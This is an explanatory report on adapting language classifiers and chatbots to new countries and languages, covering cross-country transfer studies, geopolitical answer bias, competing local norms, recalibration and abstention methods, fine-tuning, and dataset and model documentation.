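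The published figures give this claim little support. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (Aldous, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators used the same three labels (for, against and neutral) in all four regions, with agreement between 0.80 and 0.89 (Cohen's kappa) in each. Annotators could evidently apply one scheme everywhere, though they may have understood the labels differently from region to region. MARASTA is also poorly suited to testing transfer. Because each region has its own topics, training a model on Gulf sentences and testing it on Levantine ones changes both the dialect and the subject.

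Aldous and colleagues ran a competition on two of the topics, normalization with Israel (from the Gulf) and refugees in Jordan (from the Levant). The best system reached a macro-F1 of 87.2. Although they call the task "cross-topic", the training data included both topics, so the result shows what a model can do with about a thousand local examples.

### Leaving a country out of the training data

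A proper test of transfer is to train a classifier without data from one country and then evaluate it on data from that country. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, did this with 9,600 YouTube comments, a third each from channels associated with India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from the relevant country judged whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. The researchers trained SetFit, a small classifier that learns from few examples, and also gave the task to general models with definitions but no examples.

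| Classifier | Does it refer to gender? (macro-F1) | With what stance? (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit, trained on the same country | 84 | 70 |
| SetFit, trained on all three countries | 83 | 67 |
| SetFit, trained on the other two countries | 75 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 84 | 64 |
| GPT-5-nano, no examples | 81 | 56 |

For stance, the classifier lost 23 points when its training data included no comments from the country it was tested on. Too little data cannot be the reason, since the other two countries supplied 6,400 comments and training within one country used only about 2,560. The second row is just as relevant to the supposed trade-off, because one classifier trained on all three countries did nearly as well as three separate ones. Serving more countries therefore lowered performance only slightly, as long as each country was in the training data.

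Some of the 23 points must be due to language. Leaving out Kenya also leaves out nearly all the Swahili, and the comments mix English with many local languages. In the Swiss test, a new language lowered the score by about 6 points, but Italian is close to French and the task had only two labels, so that figure can't simply be subtracted from the 23.

GPT-5.4 needs no local data and trails the local classifiers by only 6 points on stance, but Koch and colleagues chose many of the comments because they contained gender-related keywords. On the comments they drew at random, GPT-5.4 scored 53 for stance, and SetFit trained on all three countries scored 64. The researchers tried only one prompt, and newer models or a few local examples might narrow the gap.

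All these scores leave out the comments on which annotators could not agree, and most of those came from Nigeria. Annotators reached no majority on the stance of 306 of the 1,623 Nigerian comments about gender (19%), compared with 1% in India and 3% in Kenya. Both the Igbo phrase *nwanyi oma*, "good woman", and "man must hustle" may be a compliment, a description or a stereotype. A classifier used on Nigerian comments would have to handle such ambiguous cases.

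### Which hate speech transfers

Hate speech classifiers lose accuracy in a similar way. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate version of Llama 3 8B on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The English version scored 96 in English, 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German. The French, Spanish and German versions scored 94, 90 and 90 in their own languages. The researchers then trained models on all 14 languages together, and others on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another.

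| Test language | Trained on that language | All 14 languages | All 14, in equal shares | Group of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

Across all 14 languages, the most general model scored an average of 3.4 points lower than the single-language models, while the group models scored 2.9 points higher than the single-language models. This looks like a trade-off with an optimum in the middle. Dataset size does not fully explain these differences. The model with equal shares used 2,000 comments per language, which was nearly all the available Persian training data, and it still lost 13 points in Persian.

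However, conflicting labels might explain it. The 14 datasets come from different projects, each with its own definitions, platforms and annotators, and a single model has to learn them all. Bokaei and colleagues also chose the groups based on which languages had transferred well, so some gain was to be expected. Distance between languages did not always matter. A model trained on Indonesian scored 79 in Persian, one point below the model trained on Persian, which had less than a quarter as many training examples.

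Detection also depended on the kind of hate. In the examples the researchers read, the models recognised crude insults and death threats across distant languages. The Spanish version caught open abuse of feminists in Chinese but missed a remark that a Tang emperor had lost his reputation at the hands of the Yang family, a historical allusion used to disparage women. The Korean version did much better on such comments.

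Slurs are another weak point, since each language has its own. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a model trained on English instructions for dealing with harmful content. After the full training, the model classified hate speech in other languages worse than it had before, and it was notably poor on slurs. A version given only a little of the training did better. Specialisation made the model less portable on some tasks, though it got better at rewriting toxic text. Few studies of national models make this before-and-after comparison.

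*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026), a study of social media in Singapore, found that the groups people attacked differed between three languages, while the way people described a threat and moralised about it was largely shared. A classifier might therefore learn the general form of hate speech from data collected anywhere and need local examples mainly to identify the targeted groups. These results are less secure because the language models that labelled the comments differed in how much hate they found.

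A model could understand every allusion and still mislabel material by another country's standards, because people in different countries judge the same material differently. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), annotators from several cultures labelled the same memes. Their labels agreed on average 78% of the time for memes about religion and 61% for those about LGBTQ+ people. Annotators from the United States and India disagreed most. Seven bilingual people with ties to both countries explained the differences. About 85% of their explanations concerned social norms, sensitivity about minorities, history or unfamiliar stereotypes, and only about 10% concerned ambiguous cases. A classifier that reproduced American labels perfectly would therefore get some memes wrong by Indian standards, and learning more about India would not settle which standard it should use.

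### Answers that change with the language or the maker

Chatbots face the same difficulty when states disagree. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced an early test of this using territorial disputes. Models at the time gave different answers about who owned a territory depending on the language of the question, and prompts could reduce or amplify this bias.

Newer models still do something similar. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) put the same statements about the war in Ukraine to three models in different languages, without telling them to speak for any country. The balance of agreement changed with the language in broadly the same way for all three models, and the pattern did not depend on any one pair of statements. The paper suggests that information warfare may contribute by shaping the text models learn from, but the experiment doesn't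 test this.

Language matters much less for ordinary domestic politics. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found no general difference between English and four other languages in the models' left–right stance, but many differences between models. Language had a comparatively strong effect on two issues, environmental protection and law and order. One likely reason for the overall similarity is that speakers of each language disagree among themselves about domestic politics, whereas Russian and Ukrainian texts about the war are mostly on opposite sides.

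In a study of East Asian disputes, *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes model bias from inference bias. Model bias comes from the main language a model was trained on, and inference bias comes from the language of the question. Both seem to affect the results in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Every Chinese-made model failed, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English. Only GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores in both.

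The paper reports that the other 15 models were inconsistent between the two languages, but that number seems to include Qwen3 Max, whose score was the same in both. The scores depend on which answers about Taiwan's status the test counts as correct, and Beijing and Taipei would not accept the same answer key. A score of zero therefore measures how far a model is from the position in the key.

### Local answer, single answer or account of the dispute

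A developer has three main options for disputed questions. Suppose users in Argentina and Britain ask who owns the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims as the Malvinas.

| Policy | Reply in Argentina | Reply in Britain | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local answer | Argentina | Britain | Who speaks for each place |
| One answer everywhere | The same country | The same country | Which claim is right |
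| Account of the dispute | Britain governs, Argentina claims | The same account | Which facts belong in the account |

Romanou and colleagues in effect adopt the first policy when they count disputed events among the questions whose correct answer depends on the region. This policy gives each user the view of their own government or schools, even if the user rejects it. If the model infers the region from the language, a Spanish speaker in Madrid may get the Argentine answer. People on opposite sides of a dispute who compare answers will also find that the model told each of them what they wanted to hear, which is a good reason to stop trusting it.

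A single answer avoids this, and it is the right policy when the evidence settles the matter. Sovereignty disputes are often about which principle should prevail, such as historical title or the residents' wishes, and more facts about the islands will not resolve that question.

The third policy seems best for sovereignty, although it is less neutral than it looks. In a 2013 referendum, nearly all the Falkland Islanders who voted chose to remain British. Omitting this result favours Argentina, which denies that the vote affects its claim, and presenting it as decisive favours Britain. A government can also create a dispute by denying a well-documented event, such as a massacre, and a model that gave both sides equal space would reward the denial. A developer who adopts this policy therefore needs a standard of evidence for what counts as a dispute.

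Practical questions are easier. Anyone asking whose entry rules apply on arrival in the islands needs the British rules, whatever their nationality or view of the claim. A classifier is more constrained than a chatbot because it usually has to return one label. Its designers can still keep the conflicting judgements separate, as Gara does, for instance by reporting that Indian annotators would call a meme acceptable and American annotators would call it hateful.

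### Whether an unadapted model is neutral

Zaghouani argues that an unadapted model is not neutral because its categories come from its training text. Using the model unchanged in another country imposes those categories on people who had no part in making them.

Koch and colleagues may have found an example of this. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were very poor at recognising neutral remarks about gender, with F1 scores of 28 and 17. The researchers suspect that training aimed at harmful content makes models classify neutral remarks as judgements. If so, that training makes a model more likely to treat a Kenyan's passing mention of somebody's wife as an attack or a compliment. The explanation is untested, but the error would affect a user in Nairobi whatever its cause.

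The argument shows that using the unadapted model needs a justification like any other choice, but it doesn't show that a local standard would be better. People set that standard too, and a government or a majority often has the most influence over it.

Ordinary labelling already favours majorities. Suppose a fifth of a country's people consider a certain kind of meme hateful, and three randomly chosen annotators vote on each example. The chance that at least two of them come from that fifth is

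3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

About 90% of such memes would be labelled acceptable, so only one label in ten would reflect a view that one person in five holds. A model trained on these labels could be well calibrated in both senses, matching local judgements and stating its confidence accurately, without reflecting the views of the people the memes attack. The low agreement about LGBTQ+ memes suggests this is a risk for gay and transgender people in countries where most annotators see little wrong with those memes.

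Hiring local annotators does not settle who sets the standard either. In Koch and colleagues' project, all nine annotators were nationals of the country whose comments they judged, but they followed common guidelines from a team based at the World Bank and at European and American universities. Under these guidelines, "He's the man of the house" is negative because it enforces a gender role. Some Nigerians would agree, while others would hear praise. The rule protects women from a stereotype that a majority might accept, but it is also the kind of outside standard that worries Zaghouani.

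Governments can set the local standard directly. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold core socialist values, and they prohibit content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A chatbot that described Taiwan as an independent country would very probably break these rules. Qwen3 Max's answers about Taiwan are therefore well adapted to local law, but they exclude the views of Chinese citizens who disagree with their government.

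The answers were no different in English, so a standard set for one country can reach users in others. It is harder to say how much of this the law caused. Bladon and Bent found that training after pretraining moved most Chinese-made models towards China's side, as one would expect if companies were complying with the law. But the law does not explain why Western models also did worse in Chinese. The Taiwan study suggests that the cause is their Chinese training text, which could also influence Chinese models.

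### Limits on adapting to local norms

Zaghouani thinks a model should adopt locally dominant norms only within outer limits, such as protection for vulnerable groups and a ban on incitement. A system that reproduced local ways of speaking while amplifying harm would therefore fail. Zaghouani describes these limits as independent of any single political tradition.

This is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because if no set of political categories is neutral, "vulnerable group" and "incitement" are not neutral either. Zaghouani concedes part of this in an ethics statement at the end of the paper, acknowledging that the proposed evaluation assumes a commitment to inclusive participation and to people's ability to contest decisions. Zaghouani adds that these commitments may need to be renegotiated in political systems with fundamentally different assumptions. But the limits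 will not protect anyone from a government that can negotiate them away.

It would be more consistent to admit that the limits have a history and still defend them, because a rule's origin does not determine whether it is justified. Calling the limits foreign is also misleading, since members of minorities, who are as local as the majority, often appeal to them against their own governments. The ban on incitement has unusually wide support. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its more than 170 state parties to prohibit national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. However, the United States joined with a reservation to protect free speech, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

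Even if people agreed on the limits, the question of who applies them would remain. Zaghouani notes that adaptation depends on institutions that can monitor a system and correct it, and that even sophisticated methods may fail where people have no meaningful oversight or way to appeal. In such a country, a developer can hardly tell whether a supposed local norm is what people believe or only what they can safely say. Collecting more survey answers or annotators' labels would not help much, because people may give the safe answer there too.

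## How to recalibrate a model for a new country

Once a deployer has decided whose standard a model should follow in a new country, the right repair depends on what is different there. The table lists the repairs roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| What has changed | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| How common each class is | Fewer people oppose a trade agreement | Adjust the scores with Bayes' rule |
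| How confidence relates to accuracy | The model is overconfident in Tamil | Rescale its confidence on local examples and let it abstain |
| What the model needs to know | Comments refer to a local scandal | Name the setting, retrieve local sources or fine-tune |
| What the label means | "Undemocratic" covers unfair shares as well as rigged elections | Define new categories, label local text and validate again |

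### When a class is more or less common

Suppose a classifier scores each public comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to oppose a trade agreement. Its developers trained it in a country where 40% of comments opposed the agreement, and a ministry wants to use it in a country where only 10% do. In the training country, 70% of the comments that scored 0.70 opposed the agreement. In the new country that score is too high, because it reflects both the comment's wording and how common opposition was in the training country.

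Bayes' rule separates the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

odds for this comment = odds for any comment × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often opponents write such a comment than other people do. At home, the odds that an opponent wrote this comment are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the odds for a random comment are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5. In the new country, the odds for a random comment are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.39 for this comment, a probability of 0.28, so the ministry should now treat it as probably not written by an opponent.

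*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) describes this correction for any number of classes. A developer multiplies each class's score by the class's new share, divides by its old share, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The change also affects yes-or-no verdicts. For both countries in this table, the classifier flags 80% of opposing comments (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

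| Out of 1,000 comments | 40% oppose | 10% oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing comments | 400 | 100 |
| Opposing comments flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Other comments flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Precision (share of flagged comments that oppose) | 84% | 47% |

Precision falls by almost half even though the classifier tells the two kinds of comment apart as well as before. If the ministry corrects the scores and still flags everything above 0.5, it will flag only comments that originally scored above 0.86. Precision will rise, but the classifier will miss more real opposition.

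A ministry that only wants the number of comments opposing the agreement can estimate it without labelling any. The classifier flags 170 of the 1,000 comments in the new country. If r is the true share of opposing comments, then 0.17 = 0.80r + 0.10(1 − r), so r is 0.10. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this method to many classes. The method works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, as long as its predictions carry enough information to tell the classes apart.

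All of this assumes that opponents in the new country write like opponents at home, and that other people there write like other people at home. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, where the assumption is reasonable because more people fall ill but the symptoms stay the same. It is much less reasonable for political comments in another country, and it is false if the language changes. If 10% of comments in the new country express opposition, but the classifier wrongly flags 15% of the others instead of 10%, it will flag 21.5% of all comments and the formula will put opposition at 16%.

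Correcting for the base rate can move scores in the wrong direction. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for diagnosing obstructed coronary arteries. Researchers developed it on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the condition, and others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients did. Adjusting for the higher rate with Bayes' rule would have raised every patient's score. But the scores in Innsbruck were already too high on average, so the correction would have made them worse. Something besides the base rate had changed, and researchers needed data from local patients with known diagnoses to detect it.

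### When confidence no longer matches accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy. For n answers sorted into groups by confidence, with nₘ answers in group m, the formula is:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 51 of them right (85%). It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. A low ECE does not make confidence scores useful. This model is right 75% of the time overall, so it could reach an ECE of zero by attaching 75% to every answer, but the scores wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

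The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found surprisingly effective. A model computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T first:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature (T) above 1 makes the model less confident. With two options and a T of 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. Developers choose the T that makes the correct answers in a labelled sample as probable as possible. Changing T doesn't change which option is most probable, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

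A two-parameter correction is more flexible. It uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

Changing *a* moves every score up or down, and a *b* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Temperature scaling with two classes is the special case where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1/*T*. The base-rate correction above is the special case where *b* is 1 and *a* is −1.79. Temperature scaling alone cannot make this correction for a changed base rate, because dividing a logit by a positive number cannot take a score from 0.70 to below 0.50.

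Medical statisticians call *a* the intercept and *b* the slope, and they often update both when they apply a model in another hospital or country. The slope in Innsbruck was 0.63, so the scores were too extreme as well as too high. On its own, a slope of 0.63 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.80.

These small corrections often provide most of the improvement that full re-estimation would. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares them for a model of pregnancy outcomes in a new location, using the Brier score, a measure of squared error. The score was 0.286 for the original model, 0.278 with new intercepts, 0.267 with new intercepts and slopes, and 0.266 with all coefficients re-estimated. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, re-estimating the coefficients never beat simple recalibration and often needed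 much more data.

Flexible corrections can make calibration worse when labels are scarce. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 labelled images to fit a correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers to an image classifier with 100 classes. It raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while a single temperature lowered it to 1.3%.

### Collecting and using a local sample

A deployer needs a random sample of the texts the model will process in the new country, labeled by local people. They fit a and b, or a temperature, on one part of the sample and measure the result on another. Guo and colleagues assume that the sample and the later data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted in the old country is not guaranteed to work in the new one.

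Translating an old test set is a poor substitute for building a new one. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a choice. On reading questions translated into Tamil, the models averaged 83.5% when people had done the translation and 92.6% when a language model had. Scores were higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. A deployer who relied on machine-translated tests would expect better results than users will get.

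The rarer class usually determines how large the sample must be. If 10% of comments oppose the agreement, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 that do. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that with about 50 cases of the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is on average more than 0.5 wide. With an estimate of 0.8, the interval might run from about 0.55 to 1.05, so the ministry could not tell whether its scores were too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases in each class for a full calibration curve. To reach that number, the ministry would have to label about 2,000 comments.

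With a small sample, it is safer to adjust only the intercept. Closed testing is a formal way to choose how much of a model to update. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applies it to heart surgery models, with four options: no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and new coefficients. The method selects a more extensive update only if the data give enough evidence that the simpler ones are inadequate.

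### Calibration across languages

Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Every model was most accurate in English. In the other languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average but confidence by only 1.8, so the models became more overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew most in Swahili, by 3.5 points, and hardly at all in Malay.

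Fitting a temperature to each language helped once there were enough local examples. The average ECE outside English was 4.1% both before correction and with 50 examples, but fell to 3.2% with 200 and 2.9% with 500. A temperature fitted on English overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident by 2.1 points. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, the English temperature raised ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%, and even a temperature fitted on 500 local examples left it at 8.9%. A deployer should therefore compare each set of corrected scores with the originals and discard the correction if it makes calibration worse.

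Some models are overconfident in other languages, and some are underconfident. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight model families in more than 100 languages. On translated exam questions, Llama 3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. Fitting one temperature to all languages together lowered Aya's average calibration error from 24.4% to 15.4%, but raised Llama 3's slightly.

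Zhou and colleagues reduced both models' errors to between 3% and 5% on these questions by reading confidence from layers before the last one, choosing the layers separately for each language, and then fitting a correction for each language. The method requires a labelled sample in every language and access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models seldom have. Both models are also fairly old. Qwen3, one of the newer models they tested, had a gap of only 1.6 points between English and other languages, possibly because its training data covered more languages.

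Good calibration on translated questions does not guarantee good calibration on local ones. Chen and colleagues asked models to report their confidence on questions written from local sources, and found ECEs from 34% to 68%. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20–50% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Du and colleagues, because the confidence a model states in words can differ from the probability it assigns to an option, and because many of the local questions were hard by design. They are still a good reason to include questions about local matters in the validation sample.

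### Letting the system abstain

A calibrated model can pass its doubtful cases to a person. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the system should answer by itself only when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a review

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the system should answer when p is above 0.90. The rule fails if the model is overconfident, because answers it marks as 90% certain will be right less than 90% of the time.

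Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were right. The first column of figures in the table shows the accuracy of accepted answers when the models used that threshold in other languages. The next two show the accuracy with a threshold fitted on local examples. The last shows how many answers the models could accept with a threshold that gives 95% accuracy in each language.

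| Language | English threshold | 50 local examples | 500 local examples | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.9% | 80% |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 72% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 93.5% | 94.8% | 62% |
| Tamil | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 60% |

With the English threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10% in Tamil. A local threshold fixes this but sends more cases to a person, 40% in Tamil compared with 14% for the same questions in English. One reason is that the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. Rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix this because it keeps the answers in the same order.

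With abstention, users therefore wait instead of getting wrong answers, and Tamil speakers still wait more than English speakers do. Abstention helps only if the deployer employs enough people who can read Tamil and judge the cases.

Chatbots can also decline to answer. On Chen and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.5 answered 55.1% correctly and 43.2% wrongly, and almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% correctly and 21.7% wrongly, and declined 38.8%. If declining neither helps nor harms the user, Claude's results are better whenever a wrong answer does more than about three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about residence permits easily does that much harm, but one about a folk song may not.

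### Supplying missing local knowledge

Adjusting a model's confidence cannot give it facts it lacks. Naming the country in the prompt is the easiest method to try, and steering vectors can have a similar effect on an open-weight model, but both rely on what the model has already learned.

Retrieval can give a model new facts by searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Chen and colleagues gave several models the results of a standard web search. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve. The researchers suggest that search engines index many local sources poorly and that models do not always use the retrieved passages well.

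A further comparison raises doubts about how much the search contributed.

| How the model received the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Original language | 21.1 |
| English translation | 25.5 |
| Original language, with web search | 25.9 |
| English translation, with web search | 25.8 |

Translating the questions into English helped almost as much as searching the web, and doing both helped no more than either alone. Yet Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Translation may therefore have helped the models use knowledge they already had, while the search often failed to find the missing facts.

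A carefully chosen local collection might do better than a general web search, though Chen and colleagues did not test one. Zaghouani recommends collections that are local, curated and documented, and warns that a narrow one can introduce local biases. For example, a system that retrieves only from a state broadcaster's archive will have more information about the country's politics, but it will also repeat the government's account of them.

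Fine-tuning costs more, and its benefit depends heavily on the starting model. Du and colleagues fine-tuned two models with LoRA adapters on 24,000 examples. They replaced some of the English examples with Tamil ones and measured how much lower accuracy remained in Tamil than in English.

| Tamil examples | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 | 13.9 points | 4.8 points |
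| 8,000 | 11.9 points | 5.4 points |

The first 2,000 Tamil examples narrowed Qwen's gap considerably, and the next 6,000 narrowed it much less. Gemma's gap did not shrink with training, but it started out much smaller than Qwen's was after any amount of training. Adjusting all of Qwen's parameters worked no better than using an adapter. A deployer who can choose would gain more by switching to a model that already handles Tamil well than by fine-tuning one that doesn't.

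These gains don't show that the model learned anything about Tamil Nadu or Sri Lanka, because the test questions were the same in every language. A developer who wants the model to know local facts needs training texts that contain them, and has to test for that knowledge separately.

Some skills carried over from English without any Tamil examples of the task. A mixture that included English mathematics examples raised Qwen's accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 56% to 84%. But the same mixture, which also included English examples of judging whether a passage answers a query, lowered its accuracy on that task in Tamil from 94% to 67%. Its English accuracy on the task stayed within 3 points of its earlier level, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

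Fine-tuning also changes a model's confidence. It reduced Gemma's average ECE outside English from 17% to about 10%. The deployer therefore has to refit any temperature or threshold set before fine-tuning.

### When the label means something else

In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags complaints about a lack of democracy, but its developers counted only complaints about elections. A ministry in Senegal tries it on 1,000 comments. Local annotators who understand *demokaraasi* in its wider sense find 250 complaints, 100 about elections and 150 about wells, roads and other things that the government shared out unfairly.

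| Comments | Number | A complaint by the local standard? | Original score | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged elections | 100 | Yes | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Unfair shares | 150 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Everything else | 750 | No | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The best possible recalibration replaces each score with the share of comments at that score that are complaints. For the 900 comments that scored 0.05, that share is 150/900, or 0.17. This brings the ECE to zero, but the classifier still misses 150 of the 250 complaints. If the ministry lowered the threshold enough to catch them, the classifier would flag all 1,000 comments. Any correction based only on the score must treat comments with the same score alike. This includes the base-rate correction, temperature scaling and the two-parameter correction.

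Giving the model more information doesn't solve the problem either. A model with an article about Senegalese politics in its prompt might correctly explain why a villager is angry about a well. But if its instructions define a complaint by reference to elections, it should still leave the villager's comment out. Fine-tuning on labels that follow the old definition would only make it exclude such comments more reliably.

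Zaghouani argues that translation and parameter tuning cannot resolve a difference between concepts, which is right if the tuning uses the old labels. But once people have defined a new category, a developer can teach it to a model by fine-tuning, or sometimes just by writing the definition into the prompt. Agreeing on the definition is the difficult part, and Zaghouani recommends involving the communities concerned in choosing the types of text, defining the labels and checking borderline cases.

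Here, separate labels for elections and unfair shares would keep the two distinct. Experts who map the new categories onto the old ones can advise the ministry on which totals it can compare with those of other countries.

New categories also invalidate the old test results, because sensitivity, specificity and the abstention threshold all refer to the old label. Similarly, *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* adjusts only the intercept and slope of existing models, because adding new predictors would be like developing a new model and would require another external validation.

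### Deciding whether to transfer the model

The order of work differs from the order of cost. The labels come first because every other measurement depends on them, and confidence comes late because fine-tuning changes it. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats the advice that nobody should update a model on new data before measuring how well the existing version performs there. A deployer could proceed as follows:

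1. Draw a random sample of recent local texts and ask several local people to label it in their own terms. Set part of it aside for the final test.
2. Compare their labels with those that the old definitions would give. If the differences come from what the label means, write new categories and label the sample again.
3. Run the unchanged model on the sample. If it makes too many mistakes, try naming the country, then a different model, retrieval and fine-tuning. After each change, repeat the tests for every language and task that the system still has to serve.
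4. Adjust the intercept, and the slope too if the sample is large enough. Keep the adjustment only if it reduces the error on examples that played no part in fitting it.
5. Set the abstention threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. Count how many cases it sends to reviewers from each language and group.
6. Test the finished system on the texts set aside at the start, and compare the result with a standard chosen in advance.

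The final test may be inconclusive. If the system accepts 300 of 500 test cases and gets 285 of them right, its accuracy on accepted cases is 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A ministry that needs to be sure of at least 94% has to either label more texts or not use the system.

For some tasks, the right decision is not to transfer the model at all. Local people may disagree about a label when the task requires a single verdict, such as whether to remove a post from a platform. There may be nobody to review doubtful cases or hear appeals. Annotators may also be afraid to give their real opinions, in which case the local sample can't be trusted. The ministry could still use the model for a less demanding job, such as grouping similar comments so that officials can read them faster, and leave the counting and decisions to people.

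## What should be documented when a model is transferred

A hospital in the American Midwest builds a system that scans local tweets for early signs of infectious disease, and it works well. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the system, and the developers help set it up for tweets from Abuja. Doctors soon find that they are ordering unnecessary tests and learning little from the system about local health trends. After a long search, the developers trace the fault to a third-party component that identifies each tweet's language. It had been trained on edited American and British English, so it discarded most of the tweets from Abuja as "not English".

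Bender and Friedman (2018) invented this case in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* to show why developers should describe the data behind every part of a system. A local test would have shown that the system failed in Abuja, but not necessarily why. The hospital's staff could have predicted the problem if they had known what text the component learned from.

### What existing records cover

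Bender and Friedman propose that a language dataset come with a data statement, a record of why the texts were chosen, which variety of the language they are in, who wrote and labelled them, and when and for what audience people wrote or spoke. Researchers tend to leave out what they take for granted. In surveys of two conferences that Bender and Friedman cite, 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

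One of their examples covers about 19,000 English tweets labeled for hate speech. Many came from Australia and North America, and about 23% were reactions to a single Australian television show. Sixteen experts in feminism, 15 of them native speakers of Danish, supplied some of the labels. A Kenyan platform that read this would have good reason to test a classifier trained on these tweets before relying on it. But the format has no field for what the labels mean, perhaps because dataset papers usually explain that already. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) adds sections on limitations and maintenance to the format.

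Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Their questions apply to any dataset and cover motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They warn that a datasheet does not demonstrate that labels measure the concept they are supposed to measure, a property called construct validity. A label that has construct validity in one country may not have it in another.

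*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page summary of a trained model that lists its intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and its results for different groups of people. One of the paper's sample cards describes a classifier for toxic comments. It defines "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make people leave a discussion, and it reports results for comments that mention groups such as gay people. It gives no results by country, although people in different countries disagree about what is rude.

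| Record | What it tells a deployer in a new country | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Whose language and whose judgements the data contain | What the labels mean |
| Datasheet | How people collected and labelled the data, and which tasks it is unsuitable for | Whether the labels measure the same concept in the new country |
| Model card | How well the model works for the groups its developer tested | Results for settings the developer did not foresee |

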